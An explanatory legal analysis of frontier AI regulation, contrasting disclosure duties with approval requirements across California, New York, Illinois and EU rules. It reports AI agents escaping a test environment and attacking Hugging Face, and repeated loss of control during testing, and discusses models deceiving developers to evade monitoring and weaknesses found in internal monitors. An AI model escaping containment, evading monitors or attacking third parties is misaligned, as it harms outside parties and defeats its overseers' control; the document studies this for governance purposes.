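# Disclosure duties and approval requirements in frontier AI law

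## Publishing, reporting and permission: the kinds of duty

A disclosure duty requires the maker of a product that might be dangerous to publish or report information about it, while an approval requirement makes the maker wait for someone else's permission. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the European Union has a code of practice for the companies that make them. The state laws define frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. All four texts rely mainly on disclosure. A company can comply fully with a disclosure duty and release a dangerous model the same day, whereas an approval requirement makes that release unlawful unless the regulator has agreed to it.

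### From training to release

A developer first trains a model on a very large body of data, then trains it further to make it useful and well behaved, saving intermediate versions and testing some of them. At some point employees start using the model inside the company. Much of this internal use is programming and research, including research on the next model. Deployment, which means making the model available to others, may come weeks or months later, or never.

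In April 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a public document covering the model's abilities, test results and risks. The system card describes how Anthropic itself decided who could use the model. Early signs in training worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review before wide internal use to check that the model would not damage the company's infrastructure. The model passed, and employees got an early version on February 24. Testing showed that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, so Anthropic released it only to a small number of partners for defensive work.

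In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, went to a few trusted partners. A legal duty that applies on "release" therefore has to specify which release it covers.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) pointed to evidence that companies sometimes used models internally for a long time before releasing them, and warned that they might have good commercial reasons never to release their best ones. By November 2026, employees were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources, who also described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones.

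Developers hold nearly all the information about the models they use internally. Once a model is public, users, researchers, journalists and competitors test it, and the company cannot control what they find. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal use produces no such signals, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them. The internal version may also differ from the public one. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let these models run code or launch training runs. Kwon and Casper describe the regulator's position as circular, since oversight requires information that only oversight could compel.

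*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists information that outsiders lack, including the share of internal computing that goes to internally deployed models, how long those models run without a human steering them, what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to make a model fool its monitors. One invited outsider, a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

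Companies would evidently volunteer some of this information. But Wagner (2004) argued that when the stakes are high, firms whose activities may cause harm resist producing information that might incriminate them, and spend money on discrediting public research that does. If that holds for AI developers, the law has to compel disclosure of some of the information, and some of it will not exist until the law requires someone to produce it.

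### One question that separates the duties

An information-forcing duty is a legal duty to produce, publish or report information, and the developer satisfies it by giving the information. A gating duty makes an activity unlawful until a condition holds that the developer cannot bring about alone, such as an approval, a licence or the end of a review period. Real statutes mix the two and their titles are a poor guide, so it helps to put one question to each provision:

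*If the developer does everything the rule requires and the government stays silent, may it release the model today?*

If the answer is yes, the provision is not a gate, however long and burdensome the paperwork. A required test may delay release by three months, but the developer controls the pace and can lawfully release once the work is done. The question has one weakness. A rule requiring a favourable certificate from a private auditor would involve no government decision, but it would still be a gate, because the developer cannot issue the certificate to itself. For rules about other stages, "train" or "use internally" can replace "release".

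Six forms of duty run from one pole to the other. The rules in the table are invented.

| Duty | Invented rule | May the developer release today? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | "Post a summary of the model's safety tests on a public website before release." | Yes |
| Report to an agency | "Send the full test results to the AI office by the day of release." | Yes |
| Follow your own published policy | "Publish a safety policy and comply with it." | Yes, once the policy's own conditions hold |
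| Self-judged prohibition | "Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of mass casualties." | Yes, if the developer judges the risk acceptable |
| Notify and wait | "File the test results, then wait 30 days before release." | No, but yes after the 30 days |
| Prior approval | "Do not release until the AI office approves the model in writing." | No, however long the silence lasts |

Publishing and reporting differ in who reads the result, and so in how much a developer can safely include. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the public high-level or redacted summaries and giving regulators and trusted third parties the sensitive detail, since a full public account could reveal trade secrets to competitors and help attackers (or a misaligned model) get around the safeguards. The regulator then has more information than the public, but no more power over the release unless another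 provision grants it.

A duty to follow one's own published policy is harder to classify. These policies, which state laws call frontier AI frameworks, set out how a developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and they can constrain what the developer does. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company's Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, and that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen protections. OpenAI released the model two days after the announcement. Its *Safety overview* (2026) lists, among the steps the company took, an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. These checks worked somewhat like an approval requirement, except that OpenAI designed them and decided when the model could pass.

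A law that made such promises legally binding would make them harder to break, but companies could still write weaker ones. The law also might not cover the cases people care about. Anthropic said explicitly that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's equivalent framework, did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview, so a rule requiring companies to follow their own policies would have permitted the wider release that Anthropic decided against.

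Under a self-judged prohibition, the law sets the standard and the developer is the first to apply it. A prosecutor who disagrees can go to court afterwards. Such a ban may well deter, particularly a cautious company with a lot to lose. But the developer still decides when to proceed, because a company that sincerely or carelessly concludes that its model is safe enough needs nobody's agreement.

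A notify-and-wait rule delays a model's release for a fixed period, such as 30 days, whether or not an official reads the filing. Large company mergers in the United States are subject to the same kind of rule. When the period ends, the developer can release the model unless someone with the authority to object has done so. Under prior approval, an overworked agency can hold up a model indefinitely by doing nothing. Some approval laws limit this delay by treating a period of silence as consent, which makes them notify-and-wait rules with a veto.

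A government can also move to stricter kinds of duty over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches such a path for training. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier training runs. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, perhaps a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Eventually a regulator might have to approve particular runs in advance. The first step is a reporting duty, and only the last is clearly a permission requirement. The second could be either, depending on whether the run may start as soon as the company submits the assessment.

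### Where the two ideas come from

The phrase "information-forcing" comes from contract law. In 1989 Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner wrote about default rules, the terms that courts read into a contract where the parties left a gap. They noticed that some defaults are deliberately unattractive instead of matching what most parties would have wanted, and named them penalty defaults. A party who dislikes such a default has to negotiate a different term, and in doing so reveals what it knows.

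*Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation* (Karkkainen 2006) retells their main example, the 1854 English case *Hadley v. Baxendale*. A miller sued a shipper over the late delivery of a replacement crankshaft, claiming the profits he had lost while the mill stood idle. The court held that he could not recover such losses without showing that the shipper knew of the special circumstances. A miller who stood to lose an unusually large amount would prefer the opposite rule, because he could keep quiet and leave the risk with an unsuspecting shipper. Under the *Hadley* rule, he discloses his circumstances because he could not recover those losses if he stayed silent.

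Karkkainen applied the idea to environmental law. He describes a "regulatory penalty default" as a harsh background rule that a firm can escape by producing an acceptable alternative. The rule forces the firm to disclose what it already knows. The firm may also have to find out things that nobody knew, which is useful where it is best placed to do so.

Karkkainen's leading case is California's Proposition 65, a 1986 ballot measure. Businesses must warn people they expose to listed carcinogens and reproductive toxins, unless they can show that the exposure poses no significant risk. For carcinogens, the threshold is one extra case of cancer per 100,000 people over a lifetime of exposure. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $2,500 a day. Manufacturers took lead out of taps, crystal glassware and other products to avoid the warning. For pollution, though, Karkkainen thought the warnings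 themselves accounted for little of the law's effect. A factory could rarely be sure that it had warned the right people in the right way, and it had to prove that any risk was insignificant. Official numerical limits let factories avoid that uncertainty, so polluters had a reason to help the state set them, and California set nearly three hundred.

Proposition 65 is not a gate under the one-question test, since a business that gives an adequate warning may carry on. The Endangered Species Act, another of Karkkainen's examples, is a gate. It prohibits harmful changes to protected habitat unless the landowner has a conservation plan that satisfies the US Fish and Wildlife Service. If the Service never accepts the plan, the landowner may not build. In its original sense, then, "information-forcing" describes how a rule gets information out of people, and a gate is one very effective way to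 do that.

Later writers use the phrase more loosely. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, in the *California Law Review*, applies it to the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal programme under which industry only has to disclose its releases of certain chemicals. That looser sense fits a bare duty to publish or report. The difference matters for AI because Ayres and Gertner's mechanism needs a default that the silent party badly wants to escape. Where a release is lawful as soon as the developer has filed something, a thin filing permits it just as a thorough one would.

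Approval requirements have their own literature, much of it by the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who studied how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) came to control the drug market. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation by two linked powers. The regulator can require a firm to run tests before taking a further step, such as releasing a product, and can use the results to decide whether the firm may take that step. They insist that the two powers be linked, because many rules require testing or reporting without giving the regulator a veto. Their example is the 2023 US executive order that made developers report certain test results to the government.

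Joining the two powers changes firms' behavior long before the regulator makes a decision. The regulator's standard for launching a product is usually higher than the firm's own, so the firm tests more than it otherwise would, and in the way the regulator prefers. Most of the cost comes from those experiments rather than the final decision. A company planning future products also wants to keep the regulator's goodwill.

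Approval regulation is narrower than gating, because a waiting period alone is a gate but involves no mandatory test or verdict. Approval can also come before the point of sale. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes it as a licence that can clear a product for development, production or marketing. The paper offers aviation as a model, where the Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and separately certifies the manufacture of copies.

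### Stopping a model later, and fining its developer

The FDA's authority continues after approval. Carpenter and Ezell note that the agency can require new labels or take a drug off the market. For AI, the equivalent is a stop power, the legal authority of an agency or a court to suspend, restrict or withdraw a model. An uncertain or understaffed agency that does nothing keeps a model off the market under a gate, but leaves it on under a stop power. To stop the model, the agency has to learn of the danger, assemble evidence and probably defend its order in court while people go on using the model. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, an order may come too late to achieve much, because other people hold copies. Acting later does have advantages, because use in the world produces evidence that no laboratory test will, and the agency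 can save its effort for the models that give cause for concern.

In AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak observe that drug companies have a strong motive to comply because their access to the market depends on approval, while fines on technology firms often amount to "a budget line". Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $10 million a day, and the penalty for releasing it without the required report is $1 million. The penalty equals about two and a half hours of sales, while a week's delay to write the report properly would cost $70 million, so a company that considered only money would pay the fine.

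On paper, a company cannot pay its way around a bar on release. In practice, a bar also needs a sanction, and if the only sanction is one modest fine, the company can weigh that fine against what it would gain from the release. The bar works when a court can order the release to stop, or when the penalties keep growing for as long as the model stays available.

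## What the California, New York and Illinois laws require when a model is released

Under all three state laws, a large frontier developer may release a model as soon as it has published a report on the model, and no official has to read the report first. New York and Illinois will also require developers to register with a state agency from January 1, 2027. The penalty for most first breaches is a fine of up to $1 million. The closest these laws come to forbidding a dangerous release is requiring the developer to comply with a safety framework that it writes itself.

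California's governor approved the first of the three laws, SB 53, on September 29, 2025 (California Legislature, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*, 2025), and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed in early July with SB 315, which closely resembles the other two laws (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

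All three laws concern catastrophic risk. They define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

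Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic report on each model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but the main penalty clauses cover only large developers.

### The framework

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the act, first requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the protections that apply once a model reaches them, the use of outside evaluators, and the security of unreleased model weights. The company must also describe how it reviews its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model or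 "use it extensively internally".

Each company decides what to write under each heading. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis of an earlier draft, the bill did not "prescribe any particular standards" and simply required developers to explain whether and how they managed catastrophic risk. The final act works the same way. A company could set its danger threshold very high, plan only weak protections beyond it, and still cover all ten subjects.

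New York's wording is a little stricter. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two states' frameworks identical, but the bill text from the New York State Senate (2026) requires a framework that "describes in detail" how the company handles each subject, while California requires only a description of its approach. A prosecutor might cite "in detail" against a company whose framework was very vague. Neither state requires anyone to approve the framework, or even the company to send it to an agency. New York's new AI office, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, may add a filing requirement by regulation.

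Companies must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the public may not learn of the change for a month.

### The transparency report

The transparency report is the document most closely tied to release. A developer must publish one on its website "before, or concurrently with, deploying" a model or a substantially changed version of it. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow the framework. A developer can meet these requirements by publishing a system card that contains the same information.

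The word "concurrently" allows a company to publish the report at the same moment it releases the model, so no advance notice is required. The company may well have spent weeks on testing beforehand, since it cannot summarize the results of assessments it has not finished. But its own framework determines how much testing it does, and the statute does not require it to give anyone else time to read the results before release.

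The laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. They exclude access whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview to partners for defensive work would probably count as deployment, because the partners were using the model. Lending a model to an outside evaluator for testing would not count, and neither would months of use by the company's own staff. When a company changes a model that is already public, its framework has to describe when the change is substantial enough to need a new report, so the company again is the one that first decides whether a report is required.

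A company that releases a model without publishing the report breaks the law and can be penalized for failing to publish. But no clause forbids the release or requires the company to withdraw the model until the report appears. The report goes to the public rather than to an agency, so no official has the job of checking it.

The attorney general can sue over a bad report as well as a missing one, because the penalty applies to a company that fails to publish "a compliant document". A report that left out the test results would be easy to challenge. So would one containing a materially false or misleading statement, unless the company made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. But a report that accurately described alarming results, such as a finding that the model could give expert help with a biological weapon, would fully satisfy the requirement.

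Companies may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

### Internal use and incidents

Large developers must send the state a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their models. In California, the summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services. It is due every three months by default, but the company may specify another "reasonable schedule" and tell the office in writing. In New York and Illinois, the agency must agree to any different schedule. A model that enters internal use in early January could therefore help build its successor until the end of March before the state is told about it.

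These summaries of internal risk are confidential and exempt from public records laws. Officials must review the incident reports that developers send them, but no clause requires them to review the summaries. New York's office may share the summaries with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. California's information-sharing clause covers incident reports and whistleblower reports but does not mention the summaries. None of the three laws provides for an agency to restrict internal use of a model based on what it reads.

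Developers must also report a "critical safety incident". California gives them 15 days from discovery, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they have good reason to believe one has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws require them to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model, if either leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The only category that does not require actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to bring it out, and it must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

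In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press). California's definition does not clearly cover this attack. If it caused no injury and nothing near $1 billion in damage, it would qualify only through the deception category, and lawyers could dispute every element of that category. The reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that monitors its models poorly will have fewer incidents to report. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents were loose and, by the company's own account, found out only when Hugging Face told it days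 later.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require an outside audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets the unredacted documents, but the company can insist on security measures, such as having the auditor read them on its premises.

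The audit tests "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which covers frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The audit does not assess whether the models are safe or the framework is good, so an auditor could find that a company fully complied with a reckless framework.

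The act ties the audit to the calendar rather than to a release, and each audit covers the company's conduct over a period in which it may have released several models. Suppose an auditor finishes work in December and finds that a release the previous February violated the framework. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. By then the model has been public for ten or eleven months. A company can be penalized for failing to have an audit but not for receiving an unfavorable one, though an unfavorable audit would be useful evidence in a suit over the framework.

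Illinois does not require a favorable audit before each release, so the audit is not an approval requirement. Its main effect on releases will probably be indirect. A company that expects an outside auditor to read its files has a reason to record why it thought a model was ready, and perhaps to debate the decision more carefully.

### Registration in New York and Illinois

The RAISE Act contains one outright prohibition. Under the text from the New York State Senate, "no large frontier developer may develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. The prohibition covers training and internal use as well as release. Illinois has nearly the same clause.

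To register, the developer has to file its name, its addresses, a list of its major owners and the details of three people whom the office can contact. The filing covers the company rather than any particular model, and it lasts two years in New York and one in Illinois unless the ownership or other facts change. No clause gives the office power to reject a complete statement, and there is no waiting period. The developer may file, pay and release the model on the same day, so the rule is not a gating duty under the one-question test from the previous section, although it resembles a small one. The only qualification is that the state has to supply the form and calculate the bill, and a developer could be delayed if the state did neither.

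The New York office could require more in the filing, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". It also has the power to consider further reporting and publication rules. It might eventually require test results, for example, but a developer could still file them and proceed without waiting for approval.

A company that fails to register faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, plus any share of the costs it owes.

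### Dates, deadlines and penalties

The Illinois entries are based on the engrossed bill. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the same penalties and start dates for the signed law.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Publish a changed framework | Within 30 days | Within 30 days | Within 30 days |
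| Transparency report | At or before deployment | At or before deployment | At or before deployment |
| Internal-use summaries | Every 3 months, or another reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Every 3 months, or another schedule the office agrees to | Every 3 months, or another schedule the agency agrees to |
| Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
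| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year; published within 30 days of receipt |
| Registration | None | Every 2 years | Every year |
| Main penalty (large developers only) | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per later violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per later violation |
| Penalty for not registering | None | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day |

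Only each state's attorney general can sue for the main penalties. Morrison Foerster notes that New York's penalties were originally to be $10 million and $30 million, before the amendment cut them. A company just large enough to count as a large frontier developer earns $1 million in revenue in under 18 hours. The attorney general might multiply the fine by counting several violations in one release, but the statutes do not specify how to count them.

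### Can a company's own framework forbid a release?

There is a good argument that SB 53 does more than force disclosure. Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release any model that crosses a certain threshold in biology until the model's safeguards have passed a specified test. If a new model crosses the threshold, its safeguards fail the test, and the company releases it anyway, the release is illegal because SB 53 requires the company to comply with its framework. Publishing a flawless transparency report would not change that. In this case the law turns a voluntary promise into a legal limit on release. New York and Illinois have copied the duty to comply with the framework.

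This reading seems right, but how much it constrains a company depends on how the promise is worded, who decides whether the conditions hold, and how easily the company can change them. The company normally decides whether a model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, and it can also rewrite the framework. It is less clear whether it could rewrite the framework one day, release the model the next, and publish the new version three weeks later. The 30-day rule appears to allow this, but an attorney general could argue that the company must comply with the framework on its website until it replaces it, and that leaving an abandoned promise there is misleading.

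A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex showed early on how much depends on the wording of a developer's safety framework. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released the model. OpenAI's framework provided for special safeguards against misaligned behavior, such as deception or sabotage of safety research, in models with high cybersecurity risk. The model had reached that risk level, but according to the Midas Project, OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it also called the framework's wording "ambiguous". It pointed to the safety report it had published with the model, which gave a narrower account of when the safeguards applied.

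A court seems unlikely to impose a large penalty on facts like these unless the framework is much clearer than OpenAI's was. Companies also have an unfortunate incentive to write vague frameworks, which carry little risk, rather than precise ones that the attorney general can enforce, though public criticism and competition for customers push somewhat the other way.

The Midas Project made a second allegation in September, about OpenAI's Astra models. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one for loss of control, and the group said it had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). An outsider can check this sort of claim more easily, by looking for the document on the company's website. But the company can also fix the problem more easily, by publishing the missing assessment while the model stays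 on sale.

A developer can meet the conditions in its own framework without anyone else's consent, so the framework duty is not an approval requirement. A company could create one by promising in its framework to wait for an outside evaluator's consent. SB 53 would then require it to wait, though the company could later remove the promise.

### What the attorney general can do about a breach

SB 53 itself provides only the civil penalty for a breach of the framework. Its clause on injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something, protects whistleblowers. An employee who works on catastrophic risk and suffers retaliation for reporting a danger can ask a court for immediate relief. A developer such as OpenAI might argue that the legislature knew how to provide for injunctions and chose not to do so for releases.

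The better argument is probably that the attorney general could ask a court to block or suspend a release that broke the company's framework. SB 53 provides that its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", and the attorney general's exclusive right to sue covers only the civil penalty. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful business practices, which can include breaches of other statutes. A judge can issue an injunction against such a practice, even if a company has only proposed to begin it.

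The New York and Illinois laws preserve existing remedies in similar words. New York's attorney general has long had the power to seek a court order against businesses that break the law repeatedly or persistently, and could easily bring such a case against a company that operated day after day without the required registration. A company that refused to register might therefore face more than the $1,000-a-day penalty.

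An injunction would let the state stop a model, but in most cases it would come after the release. The attorney general needs evidence that the model violates the framework, and the best evidence may be a report the company publishes at launch. OpenAI announced Astra two days before releasing it, which left very little time to read the material, find a breach and persuade a judge. A whistleblower could alert the state earlier. SB 53 protects employees with safety responsibilities who report a violation or a specific and substantial danger, and they can go to the attorney general before the launch.

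California has already used its general law. At the end of September, the California Department of Justice announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it had served a subpoena on OpenAI. The department had opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on November 16.

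The California Department of Justice alleges in its complaint that hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The department accuses the company of failing to follow its internal policies, which resembles a breach of the framework duty. It says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages. If that is accurate, California was still struggling to get basic facts about these incidents more than nine months after its disclosure law took effect.

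OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit singled out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident.

California does not appear to have collected a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. The caption of Bonta's complaint against OpenAI cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's nuisance statute rather than SB 53, although an unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another law. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it operates and give up profits from the practices at issue. Both would go well beyond a $1 million fine. If the court agrees, the first legal restrictions from the Hugging Face incident will rest on laws that California had decades before it regulated frontier models.

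## What the EU AI Act and its code of practice require

The European Union requires more than disclosure, but a company may release a new model there without approval, before any official has read its safety report. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice promise to hold back a model if they judge its risks unacceptable. The EU AI Act also lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, demand that a company restrict a model or take it off the market. The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026, but so far it has mostly asked questions.

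### The binding Act and the voluntary code

The AI Act is a binding law that covers many kinds of AI. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning models advanced enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. The European Commission can add other models because of their abilities, their number of users or the tools they can reach, according to its guidance. A company's revenue does not affect whether its model qualifies.

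*Article 55*, in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Act, requires the company that puts such a model on the market to evaluate it with up-to-date methods, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its infrastructure secure. It does not specify how much testing is enough or how low a risk must be before the company may go ahead.

Independent experts wrote the code of practice to fill in that detail, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the drafting of its chapter on systemic risk, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list.

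A company that does not sign the code still has all four duties under Article 55. It must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission", and the Act does not define "adequate". It will probably need much the same evidence as a signatory, since the Commission can compare that evidence with the code. But Article 55 does not itself require a company to file a safety report before release, so a company outside the code might comply with documents that it hands over only when the Commission asks. The Commission also does not have to finish its assessment before the company can release the model.

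Signing makes compliance easier to show, but the chapter states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. Breaking the code is probably not conclusive evidence of a violation either. The Commission can fine a company for infringing the Act but not for breaking a voluntary promise, so to fine a signatory that ignored the code, it would have to argue that the company had also failed in one of its duties under Article 55. That should not be hard in serious cases, because the code's main promises are to assess and mitigate risk.

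### From the compute threshold to release

A company must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The company can continue training without a reply from the Commission. Developers plan the size of a training run in advance, so the notice may arrive months before release. The three US states get no comparable early notice of a particular model.

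Under the chapter, a signatory must confirm its Safety and Security Framework, the EU counterpart of the frontier AI framework in the state laws, within four weeks of the notice and at least two weeks before it places the model on the market (first makes it available in the EU). To confirm the framework, the company must get whatever approvals its own governance rules require. It must then give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days.

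Those two weeks are the closest thing in the chapter to a waiting period, but they start when the company itself signs off, and no official has to do anything during them. A company that confirmed its framework for an earlier model has probably already met the requirement.

The framework must be "state-of-the-art", a stricter standard than anything in the California law. It must define levels of risk, describe the safeguards the company would need at each level, and estimate when the company expects to have a model that exceeds the highest level it has reached so far. The company must also describe "whether and, if so, by what process" outside parties, including governments, influence its decisions to proceed, though it may answer that they have no influence.

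While the model is in development, the company runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of training or when a new group of users gets access. Before release, it must carry out a full assessment of at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate may be a number, a range or a label such as "moderate".

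The table lists the main deadlines for a signatory.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Confirm the framework | Within 4 weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least 2 weeks before release |
| Send the framework to the AI Office | Within 5 business days of confirming it |
| Complete the full risk assessment | Before release |
| Send the Model Report to the AI Office | By release, or up to 15 business days late with an interim report |
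| Update the report on a company's most capable models | At least every 6 months, with some exceptions |
| Report serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days of learning that the model was involved |
| Report a serious cybersecurity breach | Within 5 days |
| Report a death | Within 10 days |

The EU's incident rules are broader than California's, because an AI agent's attack on another company could count as a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody was hurt and the damage was modest.

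### Who decides whether the risk is acceptable

Under the code of practice, the company decides whether its model's systemic risks are acceptable, using criteria that it wrote. Signatories must describe and justify "how they will determine whether the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". The chapter provides that they will only proceed "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". This second provision does not specify who makes the determination, but it refers back to the first. The glossary confirms that signatories make it, defining acceptance criteria as "criteria defined in the Framework that Signatories use to decide" whether the risks are acceptable.

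The chapter does limit how a company may reach its decision. For the four risks above, the company must define measurable levels based on what the model can do, including at least one that the current model has not reached. It must explain why its criteria keep the risk acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin in case the tests missed an ability or users find a way around the safeguards.

Suppose a company defines three levels of hacking ability, and a model reaches the second if it can find unknown flaws in widely used software. The company's framework allows the release of such a model only if safeguards block at least 99% of attempts to use that ability. If a new model reaches the second level and its safeguards block 97%, the company has promised not to release it. But the company chose the 99% figure, designed the test and ran it. A rival with the same model and safeguards might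 have chosen 95% and released it.

If the company concludes that the risk is unacceptable, it must improve the safeguards and assess the model again before proceeding. Where necessary, it must also restrict the model or withhold or withdraw it from the market. Because the commitment covers "the development, the making available on the market, and/or the use" of the model, a signatory could, on paper, have to stop training a model or using it internally.

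Signatories judge for themselves whether this prohibition applies, but it still separates the EU from a pure disclosure system, in which accurately reporting alarming test results would be enough. A signatory that reported an unacceptable risk and released the model anyway would break the code, and very likely the Act's duty to mitigate the risk.

### The Model Report

The company reports all this to the AI Office in a Model Report, which contains much more than the transparency report in the state laws. The company must give "a detailed justification" for accepting the risks, explain how it decided to proceed, and say whether outside evaluators influenced that decision. It must supply every test result relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the AI Office can form its own view. It must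 also include outside evaluators' reports where confidentiality permits. If no outside evaluator took part, the company must explain why the code allowed that.

In the report, the company describes how it intends to develop the model over the following six months, including with the help of other AI models, and how its next models may differ. It also describes how it has used the model to develop or oversee other models, which gives the AI Office information about internal use that the public does not have.

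The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. A company must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and may remove commercially sensitive details from it.

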